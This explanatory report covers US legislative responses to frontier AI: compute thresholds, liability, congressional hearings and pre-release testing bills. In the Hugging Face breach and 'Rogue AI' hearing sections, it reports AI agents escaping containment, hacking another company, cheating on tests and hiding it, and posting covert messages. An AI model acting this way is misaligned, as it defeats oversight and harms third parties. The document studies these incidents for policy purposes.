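# Legislative responses to frontier AI: hearings, safety certification and liability for harm

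## What are legislatures being asked to decide about frontier AI?

Frontier AI legislation covers the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars building them. Most AI law covers more ordinary matters, such as how an employer uses software to sort job applications. The frontier bills respond to the worry that a model could escape its developer's control, carry out a cyberattack without human supervision, or help somebody make a biological weapon. Legislators have to decide which models and companies to cover, what those companies must do before a release, who pays if a model causes harm anyway and, in the United States, whether Congress or the states should write the rules.

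The usual legal term for the worry is "catastrophic risk", which drafters define with numerical thresholds. California's SB 53, a statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan U.S. House bill, uses the same figures. Both texts exclude the risk from information that people could already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind.

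### Counting computation

Nobody can reliably tell before training a model whether it will be dangerous, so drafters use the amount of computation in its training as a stand-in. SB 53 defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The count includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further rounds of training) by the developer.

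People in the field call this total "training compute". Policy papers sometimes describe it as operations per second, but that is a measure of chip speed, and the threshold applies to the total number of operations in a training run. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. Ten thousand A100s would need roughly a year to reach 10^26 operations.

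Compute thresholds are attractive mostly for practical reasons. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, so it knows early whether the law will apply, and the company that rents out the chips can in principle check the figure. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small firms, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Still, Heim and Koessler recommend compute only as a first filter, with tests of the model itself used to decide which precautions should follow. Checking the figure also remains largely hypothetical. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical means of verifying what developers report.

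The 10^26 threshold rests on little evidence. President Biden used it in an executive order in October 2023, when no model on the market had crossed it, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but drafters in Congress and the states kept the figure. The European Union presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" at 10^25, a tenth as much. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) could not point to any machine-learning research showing that models above 10^26 are especially likely to be capable of catastrophe. Supporters mostly defended the threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

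Since then the proxy has become less accurate in both directions. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model above the threshold, and Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some strong models still fall below it. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that gets its results by working longer on each question, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell short of the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10^24, a hundredth as many, in a model that reasons at length or samples many answers. Every threshold the paper surveys counts only the operations used in training.

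Legislators can let someone update the compute threshold, and the bills differ on who. SB 53 has a state department recommend changes to the legislature every year. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate, lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition that takes effect only if Congress approves it by law. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official could raise the threshold by regulation but could not lower it. Raising the threshold would address the 200 models of 2030, but not the small, capable ones. A threshold might also need to come down because, as Heim and Koessler point out, the same capability takes less compute as algorithms improve.

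### Counting money

Most of the recent bills add a test of company size, so that the heaviest duties fall on firms that can afford them. SB 53 reserves its stricter rules for frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The FRONTIER Act measures size over the previous 36 months and has two upper tiers. A "large" frontier developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

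Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and base the law's coverage on how much a company spends on AI research or computing, rather than on any property of a model. One reason they give is that compute is getting hard to count. For example, it is unclear whether a developer should include the computation that generated its synthetic training data, or count repeated work twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point. They also argue that some of the danger lies in how a company behaves, such as how it guards secret algorithms or watches for sabotage by insiders, which can't be detected by measuring a model.

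*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, warns against generic measures of company size. A revenue or headcount test can cover a large company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI, but this is mostly not a problem when a bill also requires a compute test, as SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do. Size tests can also miss small companies that build influential models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, and this objection is harder to dismiss. Spending on AI is a better measure than headcount, but the FRONTIER Act requires both high spending and revenue, so a laboratory that had spent several billion dollars and sold almost nothing would not be in the "large" tier.

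### Before the harm, and after it

Frontier AI bills use both safety certification and liability for harm, often in the same bill. Certification happens in advance, as when aviation regulators must approve a new type of airliner before it carries passengers. Liability applies after someone is hurt. If a faulty part makes a car's brakes fail, for example, the injured driver can sue the manufacturer, and a court decides whether it pays.

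The rules that act before harm range from light to heavy:

- Disclosure obliges a developer to publish how it manages risk. SB 53 is mainly a law of this type.
- Pre-release testing means evaluating a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before customers can use it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would forbid deployment by any developer that stayed out of a federal testing programme, though it sets no mark that a model has to reach.
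- In a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether the developer did what its own safety plan says. A weak plan, faithfully followed, passes.
- Independent verification addresses that weakness. A private body with a government licence, an independent verification organisation or IVO, judges whether the safety measures are adequate.
- Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that a model or developer meets a stated standard, and under a licensing regime nobody may go ahead without the government's permission. OpenAI itself openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recalls.

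Liability is the obligation to pay for harm after it happens. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two federal proposals, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let plaintiffs hold the operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking incidents. Only some penalties depend on the damage done. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would fine a developer at least $1 million a day for skipping the testing programme, even if its model had hurt nobody.

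California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, combined the approaches. It would have required developers to submit safety plans and to take reasonable care against mass casualties or damage above $500 million. If a developer failed to take that care and the harm followed, the state's attorney general could have sued for damages. A bill can instead let injured people sue, which lawyers call a private right of action.

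A few legal terms recur in these debates. Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care, so the driver with the failed brakes would have to show that the manufacturer was careless. It depends on a duty of care, which is the obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Under strict liability, whoever caused the harm pays, however careful they were. Product liability is the set of rules under which makers and sellers pay for harm from defective products, and in American states it draws on both negligence and strict liability.

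A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions, such as passing an outside assessment. (*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* instead uses the phrase to mean legal protection for independent researchers who probe AI models for faults.) Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. It can work as a ceiling, which stops states from adding duties, or as a floor, which leaves stricter state laws in place. The FRONTIER Act originally barred new state obligations in the areas it covers. On 19 November 2026, Rep. Lori Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors, published a summary that changes the clause to a floor, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

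### The path of a bill through Congress

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, began as part of a discussion draft, a text that legislators publish for comment before introducing a bill. That draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, was broader and would have preempted state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). On 23 July the sponsors introduced the part on frontier AI separately, and it was referred the same day to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

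Most bills get no further than referral to a committee. The committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing, where members question witnesses, and whether to schedule a markup, where members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Members can also use a markup to update a bill in response to events. After OpenAI's agents hacked the technology company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pressed for a September markup and new language on containing AI systems, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

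A simple majority is enough on the House floor. In the Senate, a minority can keep debate going indefinitely, and ending it takes 60 of the 100 votes for most legislation, although certain budget bills are exempt. Crowell & Moring report that the Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November 2026 to advance a bill on energy permits and data-centre costs, which allowed it to move on to amendments and a later vote on passage. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats' incoming Senate majority at 56 seats, four short of 60. Both houses must pass identical text before a bill goes to the president, who signs or vetoes it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house.

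Bills also face a deadline, because they lapse if they have not passed by the end of a two-year Congress. The 119th Congress ends in January 2027, so the FRONTIER Act had less than six months from its introduction to pass. Sponsors can reintroduce a lapsed bill, but it gets a new number and starts again in committee. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced an AI bill in November 2023, and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reported in September 2026 that they were still revising it, now with Senator Ted Cruz.

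### The position on 4 December 2026

No federal statute sets general safety duties for frontier developers. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a summer 2026 paper from an advocacy group that wants such a statute, states that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. Congress does not appear to have passed such a law since. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (4 December 2026) still lists federal safety standards, independent evaluation and mandatory incident reports as proposals. Several bills and discussion drafts were circulating, but there was no clear consensus on which ideas would make it into a final law and no agreement on preemption.

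The federal government's written policy is largely voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 invites companies to give the government access to models before release, and the accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September relies mostly on voluntary measures such as internal and external auditors. The government may be stricter in practice. ARI (2026) wrote in August that the administration was regularly blocking releases of frontier models based on criteria it had not specified.

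Binding duties written specifically for frontier AI developers come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier safety statutes, and Michigan and Massachusetts were considering bills when CSIS finished its analysis in June. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that resemble what the leading companies already do had become law. Of the three statutes, only Illinois's requires third-party evaluation.

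## What have hearings on frontier AI established, and what followed?

Since 2023, congressional hearings have built a detailed public record of what AI executives, researchers and senators think should happen. They have revealed much less about what went on inside the companies. Some bills followed hearings closely, but it is usually hard to separate a hearing's effect from that of an incident or the sponsor's prior views.

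### What a hearing can do

Witnesses at a hearing usually submit written testimony, speak for about five minutes and then take questions from each member in turn. Members can send written questions afterwards. Lying to Congress is a crime, so a company has reason to be careful about what it tells a committee, and anyone can compare the transcript with what the company does later. The chair chooses the subject and most of the witnesses. On 1 December 2026, for example, a subcommittee of the Republican-led House Science Committee held a hearing on how AI is improving American lives.

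A letter asking for documents is only a request, and a company can answer it by pointing to something it has already published. A subpoena is compulsory, but the majority party normally controls the power to issue one. In August 2026 a group of House Democrats wanted the chief executives of AI companies to testify under oath, but only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could arrange that, according to *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Democrats therefore wrote to Johnson and sent OpenAI a list of questions.

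The threat of a subpoena can help get executives to answer questions. In November three Republican House chairs asked Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia to answer questions about chips smuggled to China. The Vanguard USA's *House Chairs Set Nov. 13 Deadline for Huang, Nvidia Counsel* (2026) reports that they gave him until the following evening to agree "or a subpoena will be issued". He then spent nearly 12 hours answering questions under oath behind closed doors. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that Rep. Gregory Meeks said afterwards that Huang had acknowledged that some American AI chips were diverted to China, which he had previously denied. But Rep. Brian Mast, one of the chairs, complained that Huang most often answered that he did not know or did not recall.

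A committee holding a hearing cannot fine a company, compensate a victim or order a change to a model, and its members have no laboratory for checking technical claims. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams on the Hugging Face breach argued that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such an incident. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the breach did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and has the staff to examine the AI systems directly.

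### 2023: a licensing agency, then a road map

The first prominent hearing took place on 16 May 2023, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, with Josh Hawley as its senior Republican. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked to be regulated. He proposed a new agency to grant and revoke licences for work on AI above a certain level of capability, safety tests that a model would have to pass before release, and audits by independent experts. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate particular uses of AI and to build on existing regulators.

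Hawley was doubtful about an agency, because companies tend to capture their regulators. He suggested letting injured people sue instead, which is close to the position he took at the "Rogue AI" hearing three years later.

In July Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told the subcommittee that AI could help otherwise unskilled people develop biological weapons, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*. In September Hawley and Blumenthal published a framework that would require AI developers to register with an independent oversight body and obtain a licence. Blumenthal said at a hearing that month that he hoped licensing rules would pass. He hoped this would happen by the end of the year, according to the headline of techyes' *Sen. Blumenthal hopes to pass AI legislation by year's end*.

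This is probably the clearest case of testimony turning into a proposal. Licensing went from a witness's suggestion to the centre of a bipartisan framework in four months, and Hawley put his name to the framework despite his doubts about agencies. But it was an outline, and Congress never passed it. The two senators' 2025 bill replaces the licence with compulsory testing.

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary committee hearings would be too slow. Between September and December 2023 he held nine "AI Insight Forums", at which executives, academics, trade unionists and civil rights advocates talked to senators. Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates all attended the first. Schumer reported that everyone there raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI. This was easy to agree on because the question left open what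 the role should be. Participants' written statements are public but the discussions were not, so it is much harder to hold speakers to what they said than it is after a hearing.

In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a road map based on the forums. They called for at least $32 billion of federal spending on AI and asked the Senate's committees to work out when to require evaluation before release, but the road map contained no bill text. Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* notes that Congress has done little to follow it up. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says that Congress's working groups on AI in general never got beyond basic proposals and road maps.

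### 2025: Altman changes his position, and parents testify

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 to testify before the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, had called a hearing on winning the AI race with China. The other witnesses came from Microsoft, the chip designer AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. Altman told the senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead. Cruz promised at the hearing to introduce a bill letting AI companies apply for temporary exemptions from federal rules, so the testimony is very unlikely to have persuaded him to propose it. He introduced the bill that September.

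I don't think the difference between licensing a developer and approving a single release makes Altman's two statements compatible, because in 2023 he had also asked for tests that a model must pass before anyone could deploy it.

OpenAI's position has since changed again. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Altman was privately urging Congress to reject mandatory approval and fund more testing at the Commerce Department by scientists who know about cybersecurity and biological weapons. By September, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI was asking for mandatory national rules, including testing standards, independent assessments and incident reports, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that there should be limits on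 how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei went further the same day and backed a government power to halt development temporarily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. None of OpenAI's reported requests in 2026 includes the licensing agency Altman proposed in 2023.

At a hearing on 16 September 2025, Hawley, now chairing a Judiciary subcommittee on crime, called parents whose children had come to harm after using chatbots. Two had lost teenage sons to suicide. A third, testifying as "Jane Doe", said that Apple's app store had offered the chatbot Character.AI as "fun and safe" with an age rating of 12 plus, and that her son changed within months of downloading it, according to *ICYMI* (2025) from Hawley's office. Blumenthal said that existing proposals, including his own, might not be enough, and called for testing before deployment and safeguards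 for minors, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025).

Within two weeks of the hearing, Hawley had joined Sen. Dick Durbin in introducing the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability to AI systems, and had introduced the testing bill with Blumenthal. In October he and Blumenthal introduced a bill to keep companion chatbots away from minors. The senators must have begun drafting some of this before the hearing, so the parents' testimony probably affected the timing and urgency more than the legal ideas. Unlike testimony about catastrophic risk in 2025, it involved identifiable victims and companies that the victims' families could name. None of these cases would have come close to the thresholds for catastrophic risk in the frontier bills.

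House members focused on security. In December 2025, two Homeland Security subcommittees heard about a state-sponsored Chinese group that had used Anthropic's model Claude for largely autonomous espionage against about 30 targets. *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* (Lee) lists witnesses from Anthropic's and Google's security teams. A June 2026 hearing on frontier models and critical infrastructure included witnesses from Google and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

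### The Hugging Face breach reaches Congress

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. OpenAI had been testing the agents' cybersecurity skills, and no human had told them to attack another company. Anthropic soon reported three incidents of its own in which models had left their test environment.

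Some legislators proposed laws before Congress had held a hearing on any of this. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported on 23 July that members had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let federal authorities halt AI models. Six House members from both parties had also proposed independent security audits by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. Senate Commerce Committee material shows that a week later Sen. Maria Cantwell used a hearing on telecommunications networks to ask a witness about the breach and the need for a strong federal testing apparatus.

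Members of Congress from both parties wrote to OpenAI. Ogles and Ramirez (2026), the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote on 31 July about the security of testing environments. House Democrats asked OpenAI to release its logs and to say when the agents had begun trying to get around its controls, in a letter published by Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026). Blumenthal asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment. He also asked how the company had missed nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents posted on public websites over several weeks, according to the copy of his letter at Capitol Releases (2026).

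Hawley opened a formal investigation on 9 September, giving OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and provide documents. In his letter, he accused OpenAI of redacting important details from its public account. He also called the company reckless for leaving the agents running after it noticed what he described as rogue behaviour, as Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* reports. In response to the senators' inquiries, OpenAI said it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report on what happened and what it was changing.

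### The "Rogue AI" hearing of 30 September 2026

Hawley's subcommittee on disaster management held its hearing the day before that deadline. He had invited Altman, who declined, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). None of the five witnesses represented OpenAI.

Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and risks of frontier models, gave the main account of the breach. He testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 helped compromise Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and then spent days trying to hide it. Painter called the attack "just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal", which suggests that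 a rule aimed only at hacking would miss part of what went wrong.

These figures are the most specific facts the hearing put on record, but they come from an investigation that depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, told the senators that several groups of agents had gone rogue and that at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's internal infrastructure. He said OpenAI let METR investigate only one of these incidents, with six days on the premises (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He compared this to being invited to Jurassic Park to look into one worker's death while the park refuses to discuss the other escapes. The senators could not establish whether he was right about the other incidents because the people who would know had stayed away.

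Painter mainly asked for more disclosure. In his written testimony, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), he stressed that policymakers need reliable information about what people have observed AI systems do. According to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026), he urged companies and the government to tell the public more about what frontier models can do, how well their safeguards work and when agents behave in unwanted ways. Several senators supported him. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, pointed out that nobody in government knows how many such incidents there are, since companies may never report many of them.

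Hawley was more interested in liability. He summarized the principle as "If you break it, you pay for it" and said that AI agents are products like any others. He declined to judge whether AI could wipe out humanity. He complained that executives describe their products as uncontrollable while asking for an antitrust exemption and a role in writing the rules, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

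The bill Hawley outlined is narrower than the slogan "You break it, you pay for it," which, taken literally, would mean strict liability. The bill would make companies liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly. Recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is harder for a plaintiff to prove than ordinary carelessness. The outline also includes criminal charges for companies that know their agents are capable of crimes and fail to build reasonable safeguards.

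Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, asked senators to consider strict liability when an AI agent causes death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. He said existing negligence, product liability and consumer protection law might already cover the OpenAI case, but it would take a lot of confusing litigation to find out. Criminal law is a worse fit because it traditionally requires proof of what a human intended.

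Two of the witnesses thought the larger danger lay ahead. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, said leading companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. He recommended independent evaluation throughout a model's development, closer monitoring, and preserving people's ability to read a model's reasoning. Sen. Ruben Gallego asked how soon AI systems would communicate in a form humans can't clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered, and described an OpenAI model whose reasoning was already partly unintelligible to researchers the year before. Asked how anyone could regulate such systems, he said there is no reliable technical solution yet.

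Kokotajlo guessed that there was about a 50% chance of AI research being automated by the end of 2028. He proposed that companies cut the share of their computing power they use for AI research and development from around half to, for example, 10%. This was the most drastic proposal of the day, and unlike Painter's and Hawley's, it would directly slow the leading companies.

That was awkward for senators worried about China. Joni Ernst said that China would not pause if America did, and Gary Peters described policymakers as caught "between a rock and a hard place". Gallego doubted the premise, asking why a government that restricts the internet and social media so severely would let rogue agents operate unchecked in its economy. None of the witnesses appeared as a China specialist, and the disagreement remained unresolved.

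Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, described an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, which failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. He said many small American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their own networks, and he asked for better information-sharing and a clearer federal point of contact during an attack. Neither liability nor public reporting by AI developers would help these utilities much.

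President Trump and the technology executives made their voluntary accord the day before the hearing, and Trump had called it "morally binding". Blumenthal replied that companies could choose to stop being morally bound. Kim also thought voluntary measures were inadequate for critical infrastructure. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability, but Krishnan reports that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

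### What came of it

The FRONTIER Act is the best candidate for a change that resulted from the "Rogue AI" hearing. According to Lau and colleagues, Rep. Lori Trahan's November rewrite would expand the reporting of safety incidents and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. These provisions resemble what Painter, Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo had discussed. However, OpenAI had asked for incident reporting three weeks before the hearing, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam was already pressing for containment language, and the Democrats had just won both houses. The hearing may have helped, but these other factors could easily explain the rewrite without it. The liability proposal is even harder to credit to the witnesses, since Hawley announced his legislation in a newspaper the day before they spoke.

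Testimony seems to have mattered most when the senators in charge already wanted to legislate and a witness gave them a specific mechanism or a specific victim, as in May 2023 and, to a lesser extent, September 2025. The Insight Forums had more famous participants and a broader agenda, but produced less. Hearings are also a slow way to reach the rest of Congress. Researchers had been testifying about these risks for more than three years when an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 with a public warning that spread widely online. The policy adviser Sam Silverman said then that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time.

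Congress has one source of evidence that does not depend on a company's consent. The Government Accountability Office, its watchdog, secretly tested four leading chatbots at the request of Sen. Maggie Hassan and reported in November that all four had eventually given information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) also reports that Hassan plans hearings on AI safety in the new Congress. OpenAI objected that the testers had used an older version of ChatGPT. That is a fair point about the current product, but it doesn't explain the behaviour of the version the public was using. Secret testing is much harder with a model that a company has not released.

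House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly and advise Congress on how to respond. A caucus can draw on its members' contacts in the industry but has no power to compel anyone.

A House Homeland Security subcommittee has scheduled a hearing on frontier AI and encryption for 10 December 2026. The witnesses listed in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* come from two security companies, an industry coalition and the AI Now Institute, a research group, so again no frontier developer will testify. Democrats take over the committees and their subpoena power on 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is a running list of the investigations that members have promised.

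## Should a government be able to test or block a model before release?

The evidence supports requiring tests more strongly than it supports making a model's release depend on the results. Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they can't reliably rule one out. American proposals range from voluntary reviews to a ban with prison sentences. Several apply mainly once a developer releases a model, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing them.

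### Voluntary federal reviews

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that invites developers to submit new models for federal review. Agencies must develop classified tests of a model's cybersecurity capabilities and set the level at which it becomes a "covered frontier model", according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies. It can then give officials access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "trusted partners", the early-access organisations that the government helps to select.

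A company that declines faces no penalty under the order, so it has nothing to appeal. The order also states that the relevant section does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Trump had planned to sign a similar draft on 21 May but pulled back over concerns about American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). He reportedly changed his mind after calls from technology executives and his former AI czar, David Sacks, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026).

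The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already had voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that those evaluations focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, so they cover more dangers than the order's cyber tests.

The government also has older powers that it can use without a company's consent. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, export controls, which restrict what American companies can supply to foreigners, forced Anthropic to halt access to two of its models. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Trump said in September that existing authorities were adequate to regulate and prosecute technology companies. The June episode supports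 him in that officials were able to stop access to the models, but it doesn't give developers a safety standard to work towards.

### Compulsory testing without a pass mark

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make testing compulsory. The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. It would cover developers of commercial AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, including companies that have only taken steps to start the training run. Congress would have to approve any new definition of the covered systems by law, so either chamber could keep an outdated threshold in place by not acting.

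Developers would have to take part and hand over what the department asks for. This could include the system's code, its training data and its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and the right hardware can run a copy of the model. Red teams, testers who act as attackers, would then try to get past the model's safeguards. They would look for signs of "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, which the bill defines as deceiving the people who design or operate the system. The list also includes a significant erosion of civil liberties and healthy labour markets, which seems hard to measure before release.

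Each developer would receive a formal report, but even a very poor report would not block release if the developer had taken part and handed over what the department requested. The bill doesn't expressly require the department to finish its tests before release. The fine is at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum, and a developer could incur it by refusing to hand over weights even if it released nothing. The bill has no appeal procedure of its own, so a developer would have to go to court under the general law for challenging federal agencies.

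Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls this a de facto regulatory scheme that would certainly grow into an active one. The text partly supports this. Within 360 days the secretary would have to send Congress recommendations on certification and licensing, and the programme would develop options for dealing with superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". But Congress would have to pass another law to adopt any of them, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

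That makes the bill more modest than its fine suggests. It would mostly give the government information, but it would require companies to hand over their most valuable secrets. Foreign spies would have a strong incentive to steal a collection of several companies' weights, and the bill doesn't specify how the department must protect it.

### The Senate talks and the power to block

Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating a stronger proposal in September 2026. It would have let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable". The senators were also debating a role for federal courts if officials wanted to block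 a model they considered unsafe, and companies would have been able to challenge that decision in court.

The senators also described the risks differently. Klobuchar spoke of the greatest risks posed by AI models, while Cruz referred to "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", Semafor reported. Taken literally, Cruz's description would leave out most cases of rogue agents.

For a while this looked like the only bill with a chance before 2027. But the talks had stalled by 29 September, Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Cruz told them that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, relaying a Punchbowl report, attributes the delay to disagreements with Anthropic, which objected to giving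 the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power. That account is second-hand and rests on unnamed sources. In November Cruz said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill, which would give the government a much narrower power. The government could stop a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, an outside evaluator that found such a threat would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal district judge in Washington, D.C. The draft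 would bar every other agency from suspending a model. Anthropic may want this because of what happened to it in June.

Involving a judge protects developers against arbitrary decisions, and the draft's limits would make sense if officials could reliably recognise an imminent catastrophe. Before release, however, nobody has used the model to attack anything, so the government would have to argue from test results that an attack was both likely and imminent. That may be impossible even for a dangerous model. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* also objects that the companies could pay the evaluators, though the draft allows this only if the payment does not depend on the result.

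### Shutting down a model after an incident

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), by Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let officials act before having to defend their decision. It applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing at cloud prices. A company is covered if it offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update both definitions every year.

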